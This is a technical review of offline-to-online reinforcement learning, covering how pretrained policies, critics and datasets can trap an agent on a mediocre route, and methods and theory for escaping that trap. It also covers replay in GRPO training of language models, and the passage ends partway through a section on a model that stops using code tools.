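In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a pretrained policy, a pretrained critic, the old dataset or some combination of them, and then keeps learning from episodes it collects itself. This is useful for robots because a policy trained from scratch wastes time and can damage the machine. But what the agent starts with also influences which actions it tries, so if offline training gives too much weight to mediocre trajectories, the agent may not discover better ones online.

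### How a policy, a critic and a dataset each narrow the search

Suppose a demonstrator takes route B in 1% of episodes and a researcher records 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that no recording shows B, in which case a policy that copies the recordings exactly will never try it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) measures this kind of loss as demonstrator action coverage, which is roughly how much of the demonstrator's probability for each action the pretrained policy keeps. When coverage is low, the agent may need a very large number of episodes just to see the results of the demonstrator's own actions. For example, a policy that takes B a hundredth as often as the demonstrator tries it on average once in 10,000 episodes.

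A policy copied from a dataset can cover a narrower range of actions than the data does. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, found that actions sampled from one pretrained policy were tightly clustered, while actions from three policies trained separately on the same data were spread much more widely. Fine-tuning can narrow the range further, since it often shifts probability among behaviours the policy already has. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that an action with almost no probability after offline training is hard to recover later, even if online training would show it to be good.

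If a policy does nearly the same thing every time it reaches a state, a critic pretrained on its data learns how good the state is but almost nothing about which action is better there. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, Dong and colleagues started online learning from the same pretrained policy with either a pretrained critic or a random one. The pretrained critic gave little or no lasting benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Even a critic pretrained on a policy that succeeded almost every time ranked actions differently from the critics of agents that had mastered the task through practice. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, adapting an imperfect pretrained critic is no easier than learning from scratch.

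A dataset narrows the agent's search mainly through its size. If a designer loads a million old steps into the replay buffer and the agent adds 10,000 of its own, only about 1% of each training batch is new experience. A first success on route B would be a small part of that 1%.

### What a strong prior makes difficult

The policy, critic and dataset are all priors, or knowledge the agent has before it starts practising. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, argue that a strong prior changes what goes wrong. An agent that learns a hard task from scratch usually fails because it almost never reaches informative states. It finds so few rewards that settling on one too early is a minor concern. With a good prior, the agent reaches informative states from the first episode, and the main difficulty is moving beyond what the prior favours. Forgetting also becomes a risk,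 because a pretrained network, unlike a random one, has skill to lose. It can lose that skill by learning too freely or stay too close to it by learning too cautiously.

In the two-route example, a policy pretrained on trips down A earns a return of 1 immediately, but if it chooses B only 1% of the time, its expected wait for a success there is 100,000 episodes. If the prior instead comes from someone who always attempts B and completes it one time in ten, the expected wait is ten episodes. Both priors have an average return of 1, so average return alone isn't enough to tell which one will trap the agent.

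Ma and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a prior enters online learning, each with a number for how heavily the agent relies on it:

- As initialization, it sets the starting weights of the networks, which are μ × pretrained weights + (1 − μ) × random weights.
- As a reference, it adds a penalty for leaving old behaviour, so the agent maximizes its return minus λ × the penalty.
- As auxiliary information, it supplies extra experience, so the agent maximizes (1 − β) × its return in the real environment + β × its return in the environment that the old data describe.

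The last formula shows how outdated data can hold an agent back. Suppose the agent has mastered B, which now returns 10, but the old data contain only failed attempts at B and successful attempts at A. Under the combined objective, A scores 1 and B scores 10 × (1 − β), so B scores higher only when β is below 0.9.

Ma and colleagues tested the three roles by switching each on or off across 21 D4RL datasets, which cover a simulated robot hand, a robot arm in a kitchen, AntMaze and running robots. One comparison started the networks from either pretrained or random weights. Two compared keeping a conservative penalty like CQL's with dropping it, once with the old data in the buffer and once without. The last two compared keeping the old data with discarding it, once with the penalty and once without. Each choice helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and its effect depended on the other choices.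 The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't count the wins, so the results show that these reversals happen but not how often.

Ma and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort looking for the best method on a benchmark and more on diagnosis. Before online training, the designer should check how well the offline data or pretrained policy fits the task, for example by measuring the policy's return and how much of the task the data cover. During training, the designer should monitor whether the critic's estimates match actual returns and whether the offline data still resemble what the agent encounters, then adjust how much the agent relies on the offline data or policy. Most current methods fix this reliance in advance or change it on a schedule. Ma and colleagues argue that the opacity of deep networks does not prevent diagnosis, because these checks need only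 observable quantities. They acknowledge that no general toolkit exists yet, and they do not test an agent that adjusts its own reliance.

Such monitoring would work best when the prior makes wrong predictions about states the agent visits. An agent that always takes A would pass every check, because its critic predicts 1 and it gets 1, its episodes look like the old data, and its performance is steady. To detect the problem, the agent would have to spend some episodes trying something other than A.

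### A temporary drop and a lasting plateau

Returns often fall at the start of online learning and then recover. They can also stop improving for the rest of training. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one can cause the other.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) tested several offline algorithms on a simulated robot pick-and-place task. All of them began online learning at about half the best possible return. CQL's performance then collapsed, and it needed a lot of online training to recover to its starting level. TD3+BC and IQL improved slowly.

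The collapse happened because CQL underestimates the value of actions. Suppose the pretrained policy's action returns 1, but the conservative critic estimates 0.2. The agent then tries a worse action that returns 0.5. Once the critic learns this value, the worse action looks better than the good one, so training moves the policy toward it. Performance recovers only after the critic has corrected the scale of its estimates.

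Nakamoto and colleagues fix this with Cal-QL, which changes one line of code. The critic's penalty no longer lowers an estimate that has fallen below the average return of a reference policy, and they use the behaviour policy as the reference. If that average is 0.6 here, the good action keeps an estimate of about 0.6, and the action worth 0.5 no longer looks better. An action worth 0.8 would still look better, so the agent can get somewhat worse for a while, but not worse than the reference. Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on nine of 11 tasks.

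Calibration prevents the agent from wasting practice relearning what it already knew. It helps much less with a plateau caused by never trying the better route. A calibrated critic would correctly rate route A at about 1, and the agent would keep taking it.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two problems with a formula:

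best return = starting level + drop + gain

The starting level is the pretrained policy's return or the dataset's average return, whichever is higher. The drop is the worst return during training minus the starting level, and the gain is the best return minus the worst. An agent that starts at 1, falls to 0.2 and climbs back to 1 has a drop of −0.8 and a gain of 0.8. An agent that stays at 1 has a drop and a gain of zero. Both agents have the same best return, even though their gains differ. An agent that falls to 0.2 and then masters B also has a drop of −0.8, but its gain is 9.8.

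Li and colleagues found that keeping the conservative penalty during online learning reduced the early drop in performance but limited later improvement. The penalty outperformed a looser method in only five of the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was clearly better than its data, and in those five the policy was typically already close to the best possible.

### Loosening the hold of old data

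*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, a method that starts with random networks instead of pretrained ones. It draws half of each batch from the old dataset and half from the agent's own buffer. In the earlier example with a million old steps and 10,000 new ones, this raises the share of new experience in each batch from 1% to 50%. RLPD uses no imitation loss and no penalty for untried actions.

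Without such a penalty, a critic's guesses about untried actions can grow without limit. Ball and colleagues prevent this with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. They show that the critic's estimate for any action then cannot exceed the size of the weights in its last layer. An untried action is therefore unlikely to look much better than everything in the data, but the agent can still try it. They also train about ten critics and update them many times per step to learn more from the old data. Their method, RLPD, did up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods.

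Another approach leaves the pretrained policy in place and adds a second one. Dong and colleagues use an algorithm that samples eight actions from the pretrained policy and has a small second policy adjust each by at most 0.1. The agent takes whichever of the 16 original and adjusted actions its critic rates highest. Such small changes can refine a robot's grip but are unlikely to turn a trip down A into a trip down B.

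Policy expansion, a 2023 method by Zhang, Xu and Yu, gives the second policy more freedom. It keeps the pretrained policy fixed and trains a new one beside it. Both propose an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated return more strongly at lower temperatures. Suppose the critic rates the old policy's action at 1 and the new policy's at 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the new policy's action 27% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about once in 20,000 tries. The old policy stays intact at both temperatures, but only the higher one gives the new policy much practice.

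Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) does the reverse of RLPD by keeping the pretrained networks and discarding the dataset. To ease the transition, the pretrained policy collects new experience (5,000 steps in Li and colleagues' version) before online training begins. The old mediocre trajectories are no longer in the training data, but the policy that fills the new buffer still has the behavior it learned from them.

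WSRL clearly beat RLPD on one large AntMaze dataset but clearly lost to it when a simulated hand had to move an object. To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that training should stay close to the pretrained policy if its return is higher than the dataset's average, and keep using the data if its return is lower. They tested this rule with three pretraining algorithms on 21 datasets, running each setting ten times and comparing the better of two policy-centred methods with the better of two data-centred ones.

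| Situation before online learning | Prediction | Settings | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than the data | Policy-centred methods win | 32 | 24 |
| About equal | No clear difference | 8 | 2 |
| Data better than the policy | Data-centred methods win | 23 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of 63 settings, or 71%, and predicted the wrong winner in only three. Always choosing the policy-centred methods would have been right in 27. Replacing actual returns with the critic's estimates lowered accuracy to 51% and produced the wrong winner in 30% of settings, further evidence that pretrained critics are a poor guide.

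When the offline data were better than the pretrained policy, discarding the data often destabilized the critic. In one case, the critic's error on the old data exceeded 1,000 within 100,000 steps and its value estimates diverged. When the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates stayed stable. In 13 of the 23 settings with better data, resetting the networks to random weights worked better than keeping the pretrained weights, so pretraining had often hurt.

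The rule can fail to help an agent escape a mediocre route because it uses the dataset's average return. A dataset with 9,990 trips down A and 10 down B has an average return of 1.009, and a policy that learned only A has a return of 1. The rule treats these as equal, but discarding the data would delete the only ten examples of B. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the range of states and actions in the data may also matter, and leave it for future work.

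A designer can also build the prior from the agent's own experience. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, object that a prior learned from a fixed dataset is limited by the quality of its trajectories. They instead train a model on the agent's replay buffer to generate actions with high estimated returns, and guide the policy toward the best of these. The prior can then improve with the agent, but the agent again risks imitating its own mediocre behaviour. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, warn that other methods that rely increasingly on past behaviour may explore less.

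### Keeping several ways of doing the task

Dong and colleagues address narrow priors by training several policies on the same demonstrations, running each one in the environment, and starting online learning with the pooled episodes. Because the policies differ slightly, the critic sees several actions in similar states and can learn which is better. Performance averaged 1.26 times that of the ordinary pretrained critic across the six tasks. It generally rose with the number of policies, even though the total number of episodes stayed the same, and five additional policies worked best. This is good evidence that variety mattered and not just extra data, although each result comes from three runs. However, the policies all copy the same demonstrations, so they probably won't find a route that nobody demonstrated.

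Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, start from a policy that has already learned several distinct ways of doing a task, which they call modes. They use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions, so different noise can produce different behaviour. Their method gives the agent a code, such as a number from 1 to 4, and trains a small steering policy to choose the noise according to that code. A second network tries to guess the code from the states the agent visits. The agent earns

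λ × (log q − log p)

where q is the probability that the guesser gives to the true code, p is the probability of picking that code by chance, and λ sets the weight. With four codes and λ = 1, the reward is 0 if the guesser has no idea and about 1.39 if it is certain. The agent therefore benefits when each code leads somewhere recognizably different, much like the eight agents that repelled one another in the maze. It trains on this reward alone at first. Adding the task reward too soon could eliminate modes before the codes have captured them.

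The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with this method. Each cell gives the overall success rate and the number of modes in which the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. One kind of fine-tuning adds small corrections to a frozen policy, and the other chooses that policy's noise.

| Task and kind of fine-tuning | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with mode reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object, corrections | 14%, 0 of 2 | 100%, 1 of 2 | 99%, 2 of 2 |
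| Avoiding obstacles, corrections | 94%, 20 of 24 | 98%, 1 of 24 | 99%, 7.3 of 24 |
| Avoiding obstacles, noise | 94%, 20 of 24 | 100%, 2 of 24 | 100%, 10 of 24 |
| Four-legged walking, noise | 41%, 0 of 4 | 100%, 1 of 4 | 97%, 3.7 of 4 |
| Kitchen tasks, noise | 0%, 0 of 24 | 99%, 1 of 24 | 82%, 2.3 of 24 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved success but usually left one or two modes. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the routes in the obstacle task differ in length and that training favoured the shorter ones. On the walking task, neither of two general exploration bonuses, one for entropy and one for unfamiliar states, preserved more than one mode.

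These experiments measure the variety of successful modes, so losing 19 routes around the obstacles barely hurt the agent. Variety would matter more if one of the lost routes later turned out to be better. The researchers approximate this in a simple two-dimensional task by moving the goals before fine-tuning. With the larger move, direct fine-tuning reliably reached an average of only 1.7 of the four goals, and the mode reward raised this to three. Fine-tuning through the noise alone succeeded in about a third of episodes with or without the mode reward. The method preserves modes that the demonstrations contain, so it guards against forgetting route B but doesn't discover it.

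### When poor data still help

Ball and colleagues designed RLPD to work with data of any quality, including large amounts of poor data from an agent that explored widely. Such data can help because even a bad trajectory accurately records what each action led to.

Suppose route B consists of ten left-or-right turns, and the dataset holds 1,000 random attempts that all failed. About three of them would have the first eight turns right. An agent that can retrace those eight turns and then guess has a one-in-four chance of reaching the end, compared with about one in 1,000 if it guesses from the start. This dataset has an average return of 0, whereas a dataset of 1,000 successful trips down route A has an average return of 1 but contains no information about B.

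The agent still needs a reason to go to the end of the known path. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (2023) provides one using old data that has no rewards. Its agent uses its own experience to learn to predict rewards, then labels the old states with the predicted reward plus a bonus for states it knows little about. The critic spreads these optimistic values back along the old trajectories, so the agent learns how to reach places it has never visited. This sped up exploration on several sparse-reward tasks, including AntMaze and a simulated robot hand, where learning from scratch was not enough.

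In both cases the poor data cover more than the mediocre route, and the agent uses them to learn about the environment. Ma and colleagues note that the same dataset can serve as auxiliary information or as a reference, depending on the algorithm. An agent trained with an imitation loss on the 1,000 failed attempts would learn to turn left or right at random, and would still fail about 999 times in 1,000.

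## Mathematical models of when past data helps and when it traps

Past data can trap a learner even in a bandit, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. In each round, the learner picks one action from a set with unknown average payoffs, and there are no states or routes. The setting is simple enough for researchers to prove when a learner gets stuck.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. The learner starts with one recorded try of each and from then on always picks the action with the higher average reward so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the better action's recorded try gave 0 and the worse action's gave 1. The worse action's average then always stays above 0, while the better action's average stays at 0 because the learner never tries it again.

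Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition under which a learner that never explores can get stuck this way. It depends on what they call a decoy, a false but possible set of rewards in which a worse action looks best and has its true reward. As long as the learner keeps choosing that action, nothing it observes can rule the decoy out. If a decoy exists, some starting data can leave the learner choosing the worse action forever; otherwise, it stops choosing every worse action after a limited number of tries. In the two-route example, "A returns 1 and B returns 0" is a decoy. A learner that knew in advance that the two returns add up to 11 would not get stuck, because seeing A return 1 would reveal that B returns 10.

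Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to multi-step reinforcement learning, where whole policies take the place of actions. They prove only a small lower bound on the probability of getting stuck, so the theorem is better evidence that an agent can get stuck in most problems than that it often does.

### Thompson sampling and the demonstrator's competence

Thompson sampling avoids such traps by representing the learner's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible payoffs. In each round, the learner draws a random set of payoffs from this distribution, picks the action that is best in that draw, and updates the distribution with the result. In the example above, a learner that began by considering every success probability equally likely would still pick the better action one time in six despite its unlucky results, so it would soon try that action again.

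Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, adapted Thompson sampling to start from demonstrations. Their informed version learns from both the payoffs the demonstrator received and the actions they chose. It assigns a higher probability to a set of payoffs if a demonstrator facing them would probably have made the recorded choices.

This requires a description of the demonstrator's competence, which Hao and colleagues express in two numbers. Knowledgeability, λ, measures how much the demonstrator knows about the payoffs. The demonstrator's beliefs differ from the true payoffs by random errors with a standard deviation of 1/λ. Deliberateness, β, measures how carefully the demonstrator acts on those beliefs. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × believed payoff), so at β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random.

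Suppose the learner knows that A gives a reward of 0.4 and thinks B is equally likely to give 0 or 1. A demonstrator who knows both rewards picks A. With β = 5, the probability of picking A is 88% if B gives 0 and only 5% if B gives 1. The learner's probability that B gives 1 therefore falls from 50% to 5%, although nobody has tried B. With β = 0, it stays at 50%.

This kind of inference is risky if the demonstrator has mistaken beliefs. More demonstrations average out careless errors, but a mistaken belief leads to the same error every time. Suppose true payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a demonstrator who always chooses the option they believe is better picks A over B. Judging by those choices alone, the probability that B is better is 3% if the errors in the demonstrator's beliefs about payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, 25% if it is 1, and 40% if it is 3. These probabilities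 are the same after 10 demonstrations as after 10,000.

An informed learner therefore gives weak demonstrations little weight. In the practical version of the algorithm, the learner estimates both the true payoffs and the payoffs the demonstrator believed in. It fits the believed payoffs to the recorded choices and the true payoffs to the rewards, with a penalty of λ² times the squared distance between the two sets. When λ is small, the penalty almost vanishes, and the learner can explain the demonstrator's choices without changing its estimates of the true payoffs. An imitation loss with a fixed weight, by contrast, pulls the agent equally hard toward ignorant and knowledgeable demonstrators.

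### What the regret bound guarantees

Hao and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward a learner gives up compared with always choosing the best action. For ordinary Thompson sampling with K actions and T rounds, average regret is at most about √(T × K × ln K). They prove a bound that depends instead on n, the expected number of different actions in the demonstrations:

√(T × n × (ln n + ε ln(K/ε))) + C × T × ε

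Here ε is the probability that the best action is missing from the demonstrations, and C is the expected difference between the best and worst payoffs. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the ordinary bound is about 2,150. If the demonstrations contain five different actions and miss the best one with probability 0.1%, the new bound is about 345. If that probability is 10%, the last term alone is about 6,000, so the new bound is worse than the ordinary one.

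The ordinary bound still holds in that case, so poor demonstrations cannot do serious harm on average. This guarantee assumes that the learner's description of the demonstrator is correct.

In simulations with ten demonstrations and 1,000 rounds, Hao and colleagues compared the informed learner with one that ignored the demonstrations and one that used only their payoffs, as though the demonstrator had chosen at random. Using only the payoffs reduced regret slightly, by almost the same amount whatever the quality of the demonstrations. The informed learner's regret was much lower, and it fell further as the demonstrator became more deliberate or more knowledgeable. The informed learner benefited less when given the wrong value for either number, but it still did much better than the other two.

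The learner can estimate deliberateness from the data, for example by how varied the recorded choices are. Hao and colleagues explain that the learner cannot reliably estimate knowledgeability, because a single problem reflects only one set of the demonstrator's beliefs. This is a serious limitation because knowledgeability determines whether the absence of B from the demonstrator's choices is evidence against B.

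### Demonstrations on a long chain

*Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to tasks with many states. One of its tests, RiverSwim, is a chain of states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end, much like routes A and B. The demonstrator usually heads for the large reward but sometimes makes mistakes. The demonstrations for the 25-state chain contain 250 steps. The table shows regret over 100,000 steps of practice, averaged over 20 runs.

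| Length of chain | No demonstrations | Demonstrations as ordinary experience | Competence modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11,700 | 2,200 | 180 |
| 25 | 38,600 | 33,500 | 108 |
| 50 | 38,600 | 38,700 | 137 |
| 100 | 38,500 | 38,600 | 202 |

On the longer chains, demonstrations helped very little when treated as ordinary experience, even though they contained the same steps. Modelling the demonstrator's competence reduced regret by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that a demonstrator's choices provide information beyond the rewards, at least when the demonstrator knows where the large reward is.

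The method failed in two tests on the chain of 50 states. With only 100 demonstrated steps, regret was 42,813 and hardly varied between runs, probably because so few steps contain little information about the far end. When Tang and colleagues pooled demonstrations from several kinds of expert and used a single deliberateness number for all of them, regret was 38,532, no better than with ordinary experience. With a balanced mixture of experts, regret was much lower, at 5,051.

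Several of the assumptions fail in deep reinforcement learning. The bandit version assumes fixed payoffs, but route B pays more as the agent practises. The chain version avoids this by representing individual moves, but it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can't undo using up a key. Tang and colleagues also work only with small tables of states. Even there, according to *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), exact updates of the probability distribution take too much computation in practice, so the algorithms approximate them. A deep network usually gives only one estimate of each value, with no dependable measure of its uncertainty.

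### A network that fits its data perfectly and still favours the worse action

A neural network can also create a trap. It compresses each observation into a representation with a limited number of dimensions, and it can store more features than dimensions by letting features overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap does no harm if two features never appear together, because the network never has to tell them apart.

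*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lock in a poor policy. In its basic model, the agent first chooses between two actions, S and E. The environment then activates two of three features, each with a random value, and the agent has to reproduce both values. After S, the active pair is equally likely to be features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3. After E, it is features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The reward is a base amount, 0 for S and 0.5 for E, minus the squared errors. The network has only two dimensions for the three features.

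An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together. The best network for its data therefore stores both in the same direction and keeps feature 3 separate, which gives no errors on that data. If the agent then tries E and gets features 1 and 2, the network can recover only their sum. This happens half the time and loses an average of 2 points each time, so E returns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A network fitted to E would instead store features 2 and 3 in the same direction.

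| Network fitted to | Return of S | Return of E |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

The agent correctly estimates that E is worse than S with its current network. E would become the better choice only after the agent had chosen it long enough for the network to change.

Occasional exploration does not solve this. When the agent chooses E with probability p, the network minimizes

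p × g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) × g₂₃

where each g measures the overlap of two features, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for the same direction. As long as p is below about 38%, the best network is exactly the same as for an agent that never chooses E. At the base rewards above, an agent that starts with p below about 44% drifts toward S, and one that starts above it drifts toward E. The agent's return rises steadily in both cases, so a learning curve would give no sign of trouble.

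This is a form of weighting failure. The data contain plenty of E, but the errors on E count for too little when the network decides what to store. Shi and colleagues define a self-confirming superposition trap by four conditions:

1. Every network that best fits the current policy's data overlaps features that appear together more often under an alternative policy.
2. This interference makes the alternative return less than the current policy, although without it the alternative would return more.
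3. Policies close to the current one drift back to it as the network refits.
4. With a network of the same size fitted to it, the alternative would return more.

In the basic model, these conditions hold whenever E's base reward exceeds S's by less than 1. Shi and colleagues prove that such traps require at least two dimensions and more features than dimensions. Traps can occur even when every feature is equally common under both actions. They can also occur when the network learns separately how to read its representation, but over a narrower range of reward advantages. For example, with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 in the representation, E's advantage has to be below 0.84 instead of 1.

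### How much replay is enough

If the trap comes from giving E too little weight, replaying stored E experience should help, and Shi and colleagues prove that it does under one condition. Let G be the difference in return between the best action and the next best when the network fits each one separately. Let J be the smallest extra error with which a single network can serve every action. With perfect fitting and exact return estimates, the agent converges on the best action if that action's share of the training weight stays above J/G.

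In the basic model, S and E each lose 0.4375 under the fairest compromise between them, and G is 0.5, so the condition requires a share of 87.5%. This is far more than necessary here, since any share above about 44% makes E look better than S. The threshold is conservative because the theorem holds for many kinds of network and task.

A designer who knew that E was better could free the agent from the trap by drawing half of each batch from stored E experience. A designer who did not know would have to replay both actions equally. If 90% of the training data came from this balanced store, at least 45% of it would be E experience, and the agent would learn to choose E. But the network would still give S a weight of 45% afterwards, and E would return about 0.24 instead of 0.5. Replay should therefore fade once the agent has changed its policy.

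### Tests with neural networks

Shi and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO on the three-feature task, starting some agents with a 10% chance of choosing E and others with 86%. With a two-dimensional representation, only four of the 100 agents that started at 10% ended up preferring E, compared with all 100 that started at 86%. The 86% group also earned more. With 64 dimensions, every agent ended up preferring E. This is good evidence that the trap can occur in ordinary training when the task is built to contain it.

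In a longer, four-stage version of the task, networks with two dimensions did badly whichever action their starting policy favored, so that policy no longer decided the outcome. Letting agents temporarily start from all four stages raised their final return in all 20 pairs of runs.

They then used MiniGrid DoorKey, a standard grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Some agents always started at the beginning, while others sometimes started just after picking up the key, unlocking the door or walking through it, much as in Backplay. The agents that sometimes started later had a higher success rate from the normal start in 11 of 12 comparisons. In five of those 11, the researchers had frozen the agents' observation encoder, so changes to the overlaps in the encoder cannot explain those gains. The agents may have just needed more practice at the later stages.

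Shi and colleagues continued training existing agents on two simulated robot tasks from DMControl, a standard benchmark, with one change at a time. Balanced replay gave each phase of the task a more even share of training, and the overlap penalty discouraged features from sharing directions. The table shows average returns for two algorithms, TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model of the environment, and SAC, which does not plan.

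| Algorithm and change | Turning an object with a finger | Hopping |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, unchanged | 749 | 177 |
| TD-MPC2, balanced replay | 863 | 206 |
| TD-MPC2, weak overlap penalty | 826 | 184 |
| TD-MPC2, strong overlap penalty | 783 | 103 |
| SAC, unchanged | 258 | 40 |
| SAC, balanced replay | 269 | 29 |
| SAC, weak overlap penalty | 248 | 51 |
| SAC, strong overlap penalty | 266 | 33 |

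Balanced replay helped TD-MPC2 on both tasks in all three of its original training runs, but it made SAC worse at hopping. TD-MPC2's largest gain in hopping came from a stronger entropy bonus, which raised the return to 217 without targeting overlap. In Crafter, a survival game, giving extra training weight to experience with rarely held tools raised an agent's average score from 7.83 to 8.43.

These results support the advice to protect the training weight of rare experience, but they are weak evidence that superposition traps hold back ordinary agents. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on public tasks may have other causes. Their proofs also assume that the network always reaches the best fit, or close to it, and that the agent knows each action's return almost exactly. Neither assumption usually holds for deep networks, and nobody knows the full list of features that a network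 playing Atari has to store.

### Data from a learner that has already settled

Replay can only preserve recorded experience. When an earlier learner collected the data, the number of alternatives in the data depends on that learner's progress. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, analyse this for an agent that combines old data with new practice in an environment that may have changed slightly.

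Their agent estimates how the environment works twice, once from its own experience and once from that experience plus the old data. It then considers only the possibilities that fit both estimates and acts on the most optimistic of them. If the old data are misleading or uninformative, the estimate from its own experience protects the agent, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of practice episodes, as it would without the old data. If the data are plentiful, cover everything well and come from a nearly identical environment, regret grows only logarithmically. Coverage here means the amount of information per trajectory about whatever the data cover worst. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) likewise calls partial coverage the interesting case, because the data may settle some unknowns and leave others for the agent to explore.

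Zhang and Sinclair work out the coverage for data from UCB1, a bandit algorithm that picks the action with the highest sum of average payoff and a margin for uncertainty. The margin for an action tried n times in M rounds is about √(2 ln M / n). UCB1 mostly stops trying a worse action once this margin is smaller than the gap between that action's average payoff and the best action's, after roughly 2 ln M / gap² tries. In a million rounds, that is about 110 tries for a gap of 0.5 and 11,000 for a gap of 0.05.

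Old data can help more when payoffs are close, even though the best action is then harder to find, because a learner that has already settled on an action leaves behind much more data about the alternatives.

This is not very reassuring for an agent stuck on a mediocre route, because a wrong choice also loses the least reward when payoffs are close. Suppose UCB1 treated routes A and B as single actions. Before the agent has mastered B, the gap between their average returns is 0.99. In a million episodes, UCB1 would try B only about 28 times, with a 3% chance that any try succeeded, so the data would be almost useless for learning B.

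The coverage result also holds only for bandits with fixed payoffs, whereas the general algorithm covers tasks with many steps. Zhang and Sinclair assume that the agent knows a limit on how much the environment has changed, but a robot moved from a simulator to a kitchen rarely knows this. They also assume that the agent knows in advance which features describe the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the network learns its features from the data, and in the model of Shi and colleagues, those features can depend on the policy that collected the data.

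## Language models that learn from their own past answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, each token is an action, and a finished answer is a trajectory. For a math question, a program can compare the final result with the known solution and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

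### Scored answers and entropy

Most of these experiments build on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. When the model almost never writes the correct answer, the problem is therefore a discovery failure, like route B before the first success.

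GRPO can only learn when the answers in a group differ, so the entropy of the policy matters. If four possible next tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A model with very low entropy writes 16 nearly identical answers, so if its usual approach fails on a question, probably all 16 fail. Training normally lowers entropy because it moves probability toward answers that scored well, so some of the decline is just a result of learning.

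### Two stored answers among sixteen new ones

Ordinary GRPO discards the model's answers after each update. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) kept some of the correct ones. They first trained a mathematics model with seven billion parameters for 400 steps in the usual way. The trained model then wrote 64 answers to each training question, and the researchers stored the correct ones, requiring at least two per question. Next, they restarted training from the original model. For each question, the model wrote 16 new answers, and the program added two randomly chosen stored answers and calculated advantages over all 18.

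If all 16 new answers are wrong, the two stored ones each have an advantage of 2.83 and the wrong ones −0.35, so the model is trained toward a known solution on a question that would otherwise have given it no training signal. When half of the new answers are correct, the advantage of a stored answer falls to 0.89, and when all of them are correct it is zero. Replay therefore has less effect as the model improves, much as with the original self-imitation loss.

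The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of competition problems for American high-school students.

| Test | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0 | 82.2 |

The model with replay also learned faster. It matched the other model's best AIME 2024 score after 135 steps instead of 380, and passed its best AIME 2025 score after 50. But the stored answers came from an earlier run of 400 steps, so the whole procedure takes more computation than ordinary training. The gain of 1.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 is also small, about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

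Replay probably worked well here partly because the stored answers came from a model that had finished training. Such answers are more like demonstrations by a more capable teacher than like the early episodes of an agent that is still learning. Zhang and colleagues also tried replaying wrong answers to teach the model to avoid them, but this gave no measurable improvement. They suggest that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training for old ones to be useful. They measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether replay made the model's solutions less varied.

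### Agents that stop using their tools

Replay caused more trouble when a model had to learn a new way of working. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. At first, its programs often failed because they didn't import a needed module, used an undefined variable or didn't print the result. The model soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text alone. Text was route A because it already earned some reward, and code was a route B that needed practice.

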